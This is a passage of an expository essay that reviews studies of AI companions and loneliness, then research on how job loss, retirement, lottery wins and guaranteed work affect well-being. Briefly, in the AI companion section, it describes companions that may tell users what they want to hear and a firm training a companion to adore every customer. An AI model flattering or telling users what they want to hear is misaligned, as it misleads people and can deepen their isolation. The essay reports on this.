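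Chidekel, Ho and colleagues (2025) found in *Where Teens Find Belonging* that teenagers with the most support offline also felt the most belonging online, so young people do not simply choose one over the other. An experiment could separate the effects of online and in-person company by having pairs of friends meet in person for some weeks and only online for others, in random order, and comparing how lonely each person felt.

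### What happens when people talk to an AI

AI companions are chatbots designed to act as friends or romantic partners. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people on a website for paid tasks spend fifteen minutes in one of several ways. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about seven points among the 54 people who chatted with an AI companion, and by about the same among the 46 who chatted with a stranger. It rose by five points among those who did nothing and did not change significantly among those who watched YouTube.

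In another of their experiments, 314 people chatted with a companion for fifteen minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness was about six points lower after a session than before it. But over the week it fell no faster than it did among 362 people who only answered a daily questionnaire, so there is little sign that the relief from each chat built up.

Feeling heard seems to have made people less lonely. De Freitas and colleagues assigned 1,381 people to three chatbots that ran on the same language model with different instructions. A caring companion reduced loneliness by about nine points and a formal assistant by two. The third chatbot, which would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion, did not reduce it. Feeling heard explained more of the companion's advantage than how well people thought it performed.

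Longer trials have been less encouraging. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a study of 296 first-term university students. Every day for two weeks, they either texted another randomly chosen first-year student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among those who texted a student and about 2 per cent among those who used the chatbot, which was no better than the journal.

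*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person. It is also unclear whether the chatbot Sam remembered earlier conversations, and a fellow student can introduce someone to other people, which a chatbot cannot easily do. Even so, the students reduced each other's loneliness almost entirely by text, so company can evidently do some good without physical presence, at least after a first meeting.

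Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Their first analysis found small differences, such as slightly less loneliness with voice, but in a revised version none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who chose to spend longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier and saw less of other people, but loneliness may have led them to use it more. Everyone used a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

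The largest trial did have a comparison group. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. Those who talked to the AI found the conversations pleasant, but by the end of the month they were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the comparison group. Osmonbekov reports that they also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

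Because participants were randomly assigned, the daily conversations very likely caused these changes. It is less certain that the AI itself caused them, because nobody in the comparison group had to talk about personal matters every day. Fréget suggested that the conversations might prolong brooding and make people less inclined to go out, and keeping a diary might have had the same effect. Most participants also had not sought out an AI companion, and people who do may benefit more from one.

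Taking AI away has roughly the opposite effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, one group for two weeks and the other for a day. The two-week group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and interacted with more people in person. Their mood did not change. They were still a little less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI, though only 442 of the 625 users answered that survey.

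Few of these people used ChatGPT as a friend, since 84 per cent used it most often for productivity. About 8 per cent of the two-week group mentioned asking friends, family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI. This is some evidence for the worry that people who no longer need favours from one another will have fewer occasions to meet. The worry applies to any useful machine, even one that nobody treats as a friend.

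The trials can be reconciled because they measured loneliness at different times. De Freitas's team measured it minutes after a chat, when people had just felt heard. The French team measured it after a month in which some of the chats may have replaced dinner with a friend. A chat could relieve someone's loneliness at first and still leave her lonelier over time if she keeps choosing it over seeing friends.

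The French participants felt lonelier as they saw less of other people, so they still wanted company, unlike the monkeys that lost interest in grooming once they had morphine. A better AI companion might satisfy that wish more fully, and people might then withdraw from others without minding. The systems in these trials are already old or ageing. De Freitas's fifteen-minute experiment used a version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and Fang's trial used GPT-4o, from 2024.

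### What surveys can and cannot show

In the Gallup survey of November 2026, 33 per cent of the young people had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers, whom Gault quotes, said they could not tell why. Lonely teenagers may turn to AI because they have nobody else to talk to, or using AI may keep teenagers from making friends. Something else, such as moving to a new town, may also lead to both loneliness and chatbot use.

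*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, people who used social chatbots more became lonelier later. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on later connection. Both processes may be at work, or the result may depend on what each questionnaire measures.

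*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Those who used it for companionship had lower well-being about a year later, apparently because they had less contact with people. This fits the French trial, but only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and users who were already seeing less of their friends might have continued to do so without the app.

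### Whether comfort is enough

Suppose trials found that users of a future AI companion were no lonelier than people with close friends. One could still object that these users were missing something, because friendship is more than the comfort it brings. A friend also knows you, has chosen you and relies on you, and was free not to.

Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist, makes part of this argument when he says that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known, because "there's nothing there". A chatbot might store more facts about a woman than her sister remembers, but if nobody is there to understand those facts, it is hard to say that anyone knows her. Another part comes from Li, who led the student trial and suspects that the chatbot did poorly because its users never had the chance to give anything back.

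The power to refuse matters because it gives a friend's attention its meaning. A friend who spends Saturday helping you move house could have gone to the beach, whereas a companion app answers whoever opens it. Praise also means more from someone who might have said the work was bad. Some young adults in love with AI companions, interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), seem to have noticed this. One, who said the companion had helped, could not tell whether it had given the right answer "or just the answer I wanted to hear". Another preferred AI to people because it was always positive.

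A man who had written to a pen friend every week for ten years, and then learned that a program wrote all the replies, would probably feel that he had lost a friend or had never had one. Learning the truth does not undo the comfort that every letter gave him, so if he is right to feel a loss, he must have lost something else. A hedonist would reply that only the discovery harmed him. The same disagreement arises over Nozick's experience machine.

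The argument is somewhat too broad, because people don't choose their parents, and a newborn can hardly refuse its mother. The mother doesn't rely on her baby for anything practical either, yet their relationship is among the best that people have. Choice and the power to refuse seem to matter most in friendship and romance, but nearly all good company involves someone else who cares. Baumeister and Leary's account of belonging comes close to this, but it requires only that people *believe* others care about them, and a good enough program could produce that belief.

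### People who have no one

When applied to someone who has no friends, the argument may seem to assume what it sets out to prove. It assumes that being known and chosen is good for a person apart from how it feels, and a lonely user who is happy with her chatbot may deny that. It also compares the chatbot with a friend she does not have. A housebound widow with no family is choosing between a chatbot and being alone. One of the women in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* described crying on the floor, certain that no human could or would help her. She could truthfully be told that her companion had not freely chosen her, but that would not help her.

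This reply has some merit, since an AI companion may be better than nothing even if friendship is better. In a New York pilot scheme, nearly 1,000 older people used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but there was no comparison group, so some of them might have improved anyway. Osmonbekov reports that the bioethicist Nancy Berlinger said such relief cannot replace human relationships, "but it's not nothing". *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which is mostly about the dangers, adds that people could use a companion to rehearse difficult conversations before having them with a real person.

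But it is hard to know who really has no one. Lonely people often come to expect rejection, so a woman who is certain that nobody would help may be wrong. A companion that is always available gives her less reason to find out. One man in the interviews stopped taking his medication and ended his therapy because his AI companion was helping him with stress. Most of the French participants presumably had somebody to eat with, since they began eating alone more often. A companion that is right for the widow could therefore be bad for them.

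If AI did most work, fewer people might also be in the widow's position, because their neighbours would have more time to visit. But those neighbours might spend the time with AI companions of their own, leaving people like the widow as alone as before.

### If the AI had experiences of its own

De Freitas and colleagues assume that present chatbots cannot feel anything, and Epley's remark depends on the same assumption. If an AI did have experiences, it could enjoy a user's company, be hurt by neglect and care how her day had gone. She could give something back, because it would have a well-being of its own. Their bond might then be mutual, as nearly all good human relationships are.

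A friendship with an AI would still not be between equals if the AI could not leave. A firm might train a companion to adore every customer and never refuse one. If that companion could feel, its devotion would resemble that of a servant brought up to want nothing else, and the user would also have to worry about what she was doing to it. Its companionship would be worth more if it could end a conversation or turn a user down, though fewer people might pay for it.

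Being chosen by an AI might also mean less because a single system could hold a million conversations at once and be fond of everyone in them. A person has only so many evenings, so spending one with a friend means not spending it with someone else. Affection doesn't have to be scarce to matter, since a mother can love a fourth child as much as the first three. But a user who wanted to be somebody's particular friend might reasonably feel that an AI like this didn't offer that.

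She also couldn't easily find out whether her companion had experiences. De Freitas and colleagues quote an advertisement claiming that Replika, a popular companion app, "genuinely cares about you". A company that wanted subscribers would have reason to say this, and to train the app to say it, whether or not it was true.

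## What people lose when they lose a job

Many adults see more of their colleagues than of their friends, so losing a job can mean losing company as well as wages. The classic evidence on what else people lose comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on a single textile factory. When the factory closed in the Great Depression, most of the residents lost their jobs.

Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the village, and they published *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* ("The Unemployed of Marienthal") in 1933. The researchers recorded what families earned and ate, had people fill in timetables of their day, and sat at a window to time villagers walking down the main street. The men walked more slowly than the women and stopped much more often. Loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though borrowing had become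 free and readers had far more time. One woman said she missed more than the money: "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive."

Most women were still busy, because they had to cook, mend and raise children on less money than before. The researchers described them as unpaid rather than unemployed. The women had lost their jobs but kept much of their work, while many of the men had lost both.

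The team also classed families by how well they were coping. The families they called unbroken had about 34 schillings a month for each adult, while those they called apathetic had about 19. The relief rules made matters worse, since a man could lose his benefit for helping to fell trees in return for firewood. The villagers had become poor and idle at the same time, so a study of this one village could not show which did more harm.

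Researchers found the same apathy outside Marienthal. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) cites a 1938 review, co-written by Lazarsfeld, of more than 100 studies from the Depression. The review concluded that unemployment took away people's confidence and sense of purpose, and tended to make them apathetic rather than politically radical.

### Jahoda's theory and Fryer's reply

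Jahoda later turned what she had seen into a theory. She argued that besides its manifest purpose of earning a living, a job has five latent, or unintended, benefits. It divides up the day and the week, brings people into contact with others outside the family, gives them status and an identity, keeps them active, and involves them in purposes larger than their own. She thought people had "deep-seated needs" for all five. Because a job imposes these benefits, even people who dislike their work get them, while unemployed people have to arrange them for themselves.

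The psychologist David Fryer thought unemployment harms people mainly because they lose income. In his view, poverty harms people by taking away their control over their lives and their ability to plan. A woman who doesn't know whether she can pay the rent in March is unlikely to sign up for a course that starts in June.

If machines did most of the work and everyone received a secure income, most of the harm of unemployment should disappear according to Fryer's theory, while Jahoda's implies that much of it should remain unless people find the latent benefits elsewhere. The evidence from Marienthal gives both theories some support. Poverty doesn't easily explain why people stopped borrowing free books, but the apathetic families were the poorest.

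Chan and colleagues describe a survey of unemployed Australians in which Creed and Macintyre tested both theories. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of how people felt. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. Both theories therefore seem to be partly right. However, the survey measured people only once, and depression may itself lead people to describe their days as shapeless and their money as short.

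Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, pooled studies of Jahoda's model and found broad support for it. Unemployed people reported less of the latent benefits than employed people, and people who reported less tended to have worse mental health. Pooling gives more precise estimates of these correlations, but it cannot show the direction of causation.

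Zechmann and Paul (2019) got closer to an answer by questioning people six times, while they were unemployed and after they found new jobs. In PsyPost's *New research uncovers the psychology burden of being unemployed* (2019), Zechmann said that the latent benefits and the money both contribute to mental health. Zechmann also included competence, the feeling of meeting challenges effectively, which was not on Jahoda's original list.

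### When a workplace closes

People who are ill or drinking heavily are more likely to lose their jobs, so a simple comparison of people with and without jobs can exaggerate the harm of unemployment. Economists can largely avoid this problem by studying workplaces that close, because everyone there loses their job, whatever their health.

*Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011) followed 33,070 Danish men who had been in steady full-time work and whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. It compared them with a much larger group of men whose workplaces stayed open, weighted to resemble them in age, education, earnings, past illness and many other respects.

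In the year of the closure, the death rate was 79 per cent higher among the men who lost their jobs, according to Chan and colleagues. Browning and Heinesen's working paper put the difference at 84 per cent. Few men of working age die in any one year, so the absolute difference was small. In the working paper, about 36 of every 10,000 displaced men died that year, compared with 20 in the comparison group. After four years, the total deaths per 10,000 men were about 137 and 101. After twenty years, displaced men were still 10 per cent more likely to have died, so the closures did more than hasten deaths that would soon have happened anyway.

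Deaths from heart and circulatory disease more than doubled in the first year. Suicide was about four times as common, though this figure is based on only 15 deaths among the displaced men. Deaths related to alcohol and mental illness also rose. Cancer deaths did not rise significantly, which makes the other results more credible. Losing a job is unlikely to cause a fatal cancer within months, so a sharp rise would have suggested that the displaced men were already sicker before they lost their jobs.

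Studies elsewhere broadly agree. In Pennsylvania, Sullivan and von Wachter's *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) found that death rates among long-serving male workers were 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher twenty years later. If the increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die a year to eighteen months sooner. In the Netherlands, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015) found that losing a job because a firm suddenly closed raised older men's risk of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points. A Swedish study that Browning and Heinesen cite found extra deaths among men in the first four years but none after that.

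Most of this research concerns men with steady careers, who may have had the most to lose, but women are affected too. *Alcohol-related morbidity and mortality following involuntary job loss* (2015) followed workers for twelve years and found more alcohol-related hospital admissions and deaths among both men and women who had lost their jobs. The women's problems were mainly alcohol dependence, while the men also had more poisoning and more disease of the liver and pancreas.

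These studies measure the effect of losing a job, which differs from the effect of living without one. The displaced group includes men who soon found new work, perhaps on lower pay, and a sudden loss may do harm that a gradual or expected one would not. The Danish effect on deaths was larger where local unemployment was high. Poor prospects of finding another job are a more likely explanation for this than shame, because a man might feel less ashamed of being unemployed when his neighbours are out of work too.

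Money matters too. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which workplace closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, who have stronger welfare states. Savings protected the Americans but not the Europeans. Within the United States, more generous unemployment benefits reduced the effect of unemployment on suicide. This evidence favours Fryer, but the Danish men died in greater numbers despite living in one of the more generous welfare states.

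### Pleasant days and lower life satisfaction

Unemployment lowers life satisfaction, and according to Chan and colleagues, the fall is larger than lost income can explain. Yet some research finds that people with and without jobs are in about equally good moods over the course of a day. Many people don't much enjoy working, and the unemployed can spend those hours on leisure instead.

Suppose a woman rates her eight hours at work at 5 out of 10 and her other eight waking hours at 7, so her day averages 6. Her unemployed neighbour rates all sixteen of his waking hours at 6. Their averages are the same because he has twice as much free time but enjoys each hour of it less than she enjoys hers.

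A hedonist might conclude that the neighbour has lost nothing so far. But a few people can be in despair without changing the average much. In the year their workplaces closed, the Danish men were 61 per cent more likely than the comparison group to be admitted to hospital with a mental disorder. The neighbour might also be right to think his life is going badly, even if his afternoons are pleasant.

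People judge their lives partly against what they had hoped for and what others expect of them. The social norm of working should therefore affect life satisfaction more than daily mood. If that norm weakened, the neighbour might become more satisfied with his life even if he spent his afternoons the same way.

Long unemployment generally does more harm than short unemployment, and some of the harm may continue after people find work. A recent American study cast doubt on this lasting psychological harm, but a later German study using the same methods found lower well-being for at least five years after people returned to work.

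### The same money with and without a job

Most people who lose a job also lose pay, which makes it hard to tell Jahoda's explanation from Fryer's. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated the two explanations in an experiment with Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. The refugees had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar, and Bangladeshi law bars them from formal employment. The researchers recruited 745 adults aged 18 to 45 who had not worked for at least two weeks, about 30 per cent of them women. On a standard questionnaire, 78 per cent of the refugees counted as depressed.

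The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps to three conditions for eight weeks:

- In 33 blocks, participants received 50 taka a week, about 60 US cents, for answering a five-minute weekly survey.
- In another 33, they received 450 taka a week for the same survey, enough to at least double what a refugee could normally consume.
- In the other 83, they earned an average of 450 taka a week by working about three days.

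The job was to walk through the block four times a day and mark on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing, such as napping or sitting at a tea stall. It took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told the workers that aid organisations would use the information to improve their services.

Work did much more good than cash. On an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction and four other measures, the workers scored 0.21 units higher than the low-paid survey group. The cash group scored only 0.06 higher, which could have been chance. The workers' depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 in a year-long counselling programme for Rohingya mothers in the camps. The workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. Life satisfaction, though, rose significantly with both cash and work.

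After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work. Roughly two-thirds were willing to do it without pay. More than half chose unpaid work even when they could have had 200 taka for answering a short survey instead. The average refugee had about that much in savings.

Hope of a permanent job might explain some of this enthusiasm. To test that, the researchers gave half the participants a certificate they could show to employers, but it made no difference to the workers' well-being. Six weeks after the job ended, the former workers were no more likely than the cash group to have a job or to expect one, but they still felt better and less stressed than the low-paid survey group.

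Several of Jahoda's latent benefits seem to explain little of the gain. Some workers received a calendar showing their working days in advance, but they did no better than those who learned their schedule week by week. This is only weak evidence that time structure doesn't matter, because both groups had working days to organise their week around. Workers had only about half a conversation a day more than the cash group, a difference that could have been chance. Workers and the cash group also reported spending their time in much the same way. Workers who had been most idle before the experiment gained no more than the rest.

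The clearest change was in how much people felt they mattered to their families. Men who worked ranked themselves higher in the family than before, while men who received only cash ranked themselves lower, though both groups brought home the same amount. Women ranked themselves higher in either case. The community regarded men as breadwinners, so men may have needed to earn the money to gain any standing from it.

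Fryer could fairly object that eight weeks of cash is not financial security, because a refugee who knows the payments will soon stop still can't plan for next year. The experiment also had no group that received the cash while doing an equally demanding unpaid task from the start, so it can't show whether the refugees benefited from employment or from work of any kind. Their willingness to carry on unpaid suggests the work had some value of its own, but they had already been employees for two months, which may have influenced that willingness.

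### Marienthal ninety years later

From October 2020 to March 2024, the Austrian employment service offered a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, who had been out of work for nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped to design the scheme and evaluated it. Participants first trained for about eight weeks. Most then worked for a new social enterprise, where they restored furniture, tended public gardens and helped elderly neighbours. Others joined ordinary employers, who received a wage subsidy. Everyone earned at least the minimum wage for their occupation. Nobody refused the job, although they could have done so without losing benefits.

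Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start work four months before the other. In February 2021, when only the first group had started, it had about 392 euros a month more than the group still waiting and scored 0.73 on a well-being scale from 0 to 1, against 0.58.

They also scored higher on an index of the manifest and latent benefits of work. The clearest improvements were in financial strain and social recognition. Time structure, collective purpose and social interaction improved too, but those improvements could have been due to chance. There was no clear effect on depression or anxiety. Only about 43 people answered most of these questions, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

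Because the jobs also raised people's incomes, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the work itself. Consistent with Fryer's theory, people still waiting for their jobs already reported higher well-being and status than unemployed people in similar towns, perhaps because they could now plan ahead. But only about a third of those approached in the other towns answered the survey, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

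The gains largely persisted in later years, and Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the scheme took jobs from other residents. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, in its journal version, estimates the cost at 237 euros per participant per month.

### How many hours are enough

The refugees worked only about seven and a half hours a week, which suggests that people can gain the psychological benefits of a job without working full-time. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues, 2019) supports this with surveys that followed more than 70,000 people in Britain between 2009 and 2018. When people without a job began working eight hours a week or less, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30 per cent on average. Longer hours brought no clear further benefit.

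Eight hours' pay rarely lifts anyone out of poverty, so money probably doesn't explain most of this improvement. But people whose health is already improving may be more likely to take a small job, and a survey can't entirely rule this out. The refugee experiment avoids that problem because work was assigned at random.

If one day of work a week is enough, Keynes's fifteen-hour week would be more than enough. But a woman who works only on Saturdays can also tell people she has a job. If much of the benefit comes from being able to say that, the finding is better evidence of a social norm that people should work than of how much activity a person needs.

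### Friends, poverty and stigma

There is only weak evidence that losing a workplace leaves people short of company. Chan and colleagues cite surveys across Europe in which unemployed people did not necessarily see less of their friends and family. In some countries they were more likely than people with jobs to be among the most sociable. This fits the Australian survey, in which social contact did not predict how unemployed people felt.

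Unemployed people take part less in clubs and in outings that cost money. Poverty seems to explain much of this. For example, a man who cannot buy a round of drinks may stop going to the pub. Unemployed people also tend to mix with others who have no job, perhaps to avoid people who would look down on them. A secure income should make it easier for them to join clubs and go out, but it might do little to change whom they mix with while most people still have jobs.

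The new scheme in Marienthal gives some reason to think that jobs still help people socially. Lehner and Kasy (2025) write in *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing, Eliminates Long-Term Unemployment* that participants had more people they could rely on. But participants also had more money and felt more respected, and either could have made it easier to see people.

### Jobs where people expect them

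In a society that expects adults to have jobs, losing one seriously harms many people. A job can therefore be a need in Wiggins's categorical sense, at least for people who have no other way to get what it provides. Even now, not every adult needs a job, since most people who choose to retire do well without one.

All these studies took place where people still expected working-age men, at least, to earn a living. They are therefore a better guide to job loss that affects only some people than to a world where hardly anyone has a job, because an unemployed man there would have few working neighbours to compare himself with.

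Income support could still disappoint during the transition to such a world. The refugee men who received cash had as much to give their families as the men who worked, yet they felt less valuable at home. If families still expect fathers to earn, fathers may feel useless even when government payments replace their wages.

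## How people fare when they do not have to work

Many adults already live without a job, or could afford to, and do not count as unemployed. Comparing a laid-off factory worker with a retired teacher, a mother at home with small children or a lottery winner helps to show what harmed the worker.

Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence on such groups in September 2026, using studies from OECD countries, China, India and the Gulf states. They think three things explain why some people do well without a job and others badly: whether they chose it, whether something else gives them the latent benefits of a job, and what their society expects of them and does to support them. They selected studies by judgement and did not pool the results, so the review can show that a factor matters in several settings but not how much compared with the others.

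| Comparison | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|
| Lottery winners and other people with jobs | Whether people work only for the money |
| People who chose to retire and people who had to | Whether choice matters when neither group has a job |
| Mothers at home who want to be there and those who would rather have a job | Whether the job or the preference matters more |
| Unemployed people before and after they reach pension age | The effect of the norm to work |
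| Gulf citizens in guaranteed public jobs and citizens in private ones | Whether people can be content in a job the market did not create |
| People who receive regular cash by lot and people who do not | The effect of a more secure income |

### Lottery winners

Between 85 and 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working in the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed. In 2026 dollars, the average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one American study. Spread over forty years, $400,000 is $10,000 a year, so many of the Swedish winners could not have afforded to stop working.

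The American winners are better evidence that people work for more than money. Those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, which most people could live on for life. But that is less than the average for all the winners, so those who stopped must have won considerably more. A large enough prize seems to lead some people to stop working. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to how they saw themselves or they found their jobs rewarding, and older winners were more likely to retire.

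Many lottery winners used the money to work less. Some Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, and others shortened their hours. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2015) found, in a large sample of Swedish lottery players, that winning led to a modest drop in earnings that was immediate and lasting. The published version estimates that over a lifetime a winner aged 20 earns about 17 kronor less for every 100 won, and a winner aged 60 about 4 kronor less. According to the research network J-PAL, hourly pay hardly changed and the drop came mainly from shorter hours. Most winners stayed with the same employer in the same occupation. Their spouses' earnings also fell, but by less than half as much.

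Winning a large prize also made people more satisfied with their lives, though not necessarily happier, than those who had won little or nothing, according to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. Better finances were a strong reason, and shorter working hours may have been another. None of this shows why winners kept their jobs. They may have enjoyed the work or their colleagues, or not wanted to be the only person they knew without a job.

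### Choosing to be without a job

Most retirees do well. In several large American surveys, more than 90 per cent are satisfied with their lives, even though incomes and health tend to decline at that age. The psychologist Mo Wang followed people into retirement and found that about 70 per cent felt much the same before and after. About a quarter felt worse at first and then recovered, and about 5 per cent, often people leaving stressful jobs, felt steadily better. Wang found no group whose well-being fell permanently. However, the samples included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, so they may have missed those who fared worst.

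Between 20 and 30 per cent of people who retire feel that they had no choice, because they were ill, had lost their job or had to look after someone. In several countries these people report lower physical and mental well-being than those who chose to retire, even after researchers adjust for health, income and the kind of job they had. But researchers usually rely on retirees' own accounts of whether they had a choice, and depressed people may be more inclined to say that their employer pushed them out.

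Ciciolla, Curlee and Luthar, whose study Chan and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern among mothers. How well a mother was doing depended less on whether she had a job than on whether she wanted one. Mothers at home who wished they had a job fared worst, even compared with mothers who had taken a job for the money and would rather have been at home. All these women had children to look after, so the study compares wanted and unwanted employment, not work and idleness.

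### What retirement can cost

Retirees can be satisfied with their lives while their memory gets worse. The economists Rohwedder and Willis compared countries with different pension rules, which lead people in some countries to retire years earlier than people in others, regardless of how sharp they are. They found that early retirement significantly reduced cognitive ability. Countries also differ in schooling and health care, which could distort the comparison, but later studies within the United States and Britain found the same effect. Other research found that the effect was worse for men than for women.

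The usual explanation is that people lose mental abilities they stop using. If so, demanding activity would help, even if it isn't a job. In studies that Chan and colleagues cite, older people who take part in the arts or help others tend to stay mentally sharper. But people whose memory is failing may also give up such activities, so the activities may protect the mind less than these studies suggest.

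Retirement is associated with a small average loss of purpose. But people who leave physically hard jobs with little freedom often gain purpose, as do people of lower social and economic standing. Their jobs may have taken up time and energy they needed for things they cared about more.

### Retiring from unemployment

Suppose a German man loses his job at 57, cannot find another, and starts to draw a pension at 61. He still has no job, but now nobody expects him to have one.

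In *Changing Identity* (2011), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb used this change from unemployed to retired to study the norm that people should work. From a yearly survey of German households between 1984 and 2009, they selected 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years before retiring and did not intend to work again. They compared each person's life satisfaction at the last interview before retirement with that at the first interview after it. They did the same for about 2,100 people who had retired from jobs.

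When unemployed people retired, their average satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and stayed near the new level for years. About 43 per cent of them became more satisfied and 27 per cent became less satisfied. Among people who retired from jobs, the average stayed at 7.2.

Money explains little of the gain. The unemployed group's household income, adjusted for household size, rose by only about 6 per cent, and the gain remained after Hetschko and colleagues allowed for changes in income, health and family life. It was clear among men, but among women it appeared only in those who had also been unemployed earlier in life.

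Hetschko and colleagues explain the result with a theory of identity, in which people are more satisfied when they live up to what others expect of someone in their position. People of working age are expected to work, but pensioners are not. Unemployed people therefore become more satisfied when they retire, because they start to meet expectations without doing anything differently. People who retire from a job were already meeting them, so their satisfaction stays the same.

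They conclude that breaking the norm to work is "solely responsible" for the lasting harm that unemployment does to well-being. They argue that a lack of time structure, activity or social contact cannot be the cause, because retirement restores none of these. That goes too far, because they assumed that people's routines stayed the same and did not measure them. Retirement also changes more than a person's status. A pensioner no longer has to look for jobs or fear rejection, and cannot lose his pension for turning down an offer. Fryer, who blamed the harm of unemployment on insecurity and lost control, would expect relief from these pressures alone to help.

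*Why Life Gets Better After Age 50, for Some* (van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues, 2024) helps distinguish between these explanations. It covers ten European countries, where the earliest age for a public pension depends on a person's country and year of birth, so it can compare people of the same age, only some of whom had reached pension age. According to the Tinbergen Institute's summary of the same title (2025), depression rates among unemployed men fell by an average of 23 percentage points after they passed this age. Their distress did not fall before then, and it kept falling as more men of their age retired. Unemployed women, employed men and people on disability benefits did not show the same improvement.

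The result for women supports the explanation based on the norm to work. Unemployed women who reached pension age could also stop looking for jobs and draw a secure income, so they should have improved too if relief and security were the main cause. The norm appears to be stricter for men. In another German study, by Knabe, Schöb and Weimann, living with a partner made unemployment harder on men's life satisfaction and easier on women's. The continued improvement as other men retired also fits the norm better than it fits security, because a man's own pension did not depend on how many of his friends had one. The result for disability benefits is less informative, because people who receive them are already excused from both having a job and looking for one.

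Retiring from unemployment also complicates the idea that choice matters most. German law obliged many of the people in the study to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension. On a poster about their results, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb report that the gain was even larger for those who retired because of outside circumstances rather than by their own decision. Compulsory retirement may be a relief to people who have searched long and hopelessly for work, even though it may hurt those who lose a job they valued.

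Even after retiring, the formerly unemployed were about 0.7 points less satisfied than people who had retired from jobs. Their last spell of unemployment may not have caused this gap. Hetschko and colleagues looked separately at 258 of them who still had a job three years before they retired. Their average satisfaction in that job was 6.3, already a point below the average for people who would keep their jobs until retirement. It was almost the same while they were unemployed, and rose to 6.6 once they had retired. Their satisfaction may have been low before they lost their jobs because they saw the loss coming, or because people who are less satisfied with life are more likely to lose their jobs.

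### Where many people are out of work

If unemployed people suffer because they break a norm of working, they should suffer less where many others are unemployed too. Hetschko and colleagues cite studies from Britain, Germany, Australia and South Africa which found that the gap in well-being between people with and without jobs was narrower in regions with higher unemployment. In Britain, unemployment also did less harm to people whose partner or other adults at home were out of work.

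The economists Stutzer and Lalive measured the norm to work more directly, using each region's support for cutting unemployment benefits in a referendum. Being unemployed lowered well-being more in regions where support for the cut was stronger. Chan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies, which found that unemployment also did more harm in countries with a stronger norm to work.

Other things could narrow the gap as well. In a town with high unemployment, someone without a job has more neighbours who are free during the day. The unemployed there may also include more healthy and capable people who would have jobs elsewhere. The gap may also narrow partly because people with jobs feel worse. Some studies find that their well-being falls when others around them are out of work, perhaps because they fear losing their own jobs or dare not leave ones they dislike.

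Being unemployed alongside others does not always protect people. Many people in Marienthal, who were also very poor, became apathetic even though their neighbours were out of work too, and the Danish workplace closures led to more deaths where local unemployment was high. A weaker norm of working may make people more satisfied with life without a job, but they still need food and something to do.

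### Volunteering, hobbies and guaranteed jobs

Many retirees find their own things to do. Those who volunteer tend to be healthier and more satisfied with their lives and to have a stronger sense of purpose. Chan and colleagues report benefits from as little as one hour of volunteering a week, with only small further gains beyond two hours. That is less than the eight hours of paid work a week that seemed to be enough for people's mental health in Britain. The benefits are larger for people who do a variety of things and feel appreciated.

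These figures may overstate the benefits of volunteering, because healthy and sociable people are more likely to volunteer. They also come from older adults, many of whom have a pension and long-standing friends and need less from volunteering than a lonely 25-year-old would.

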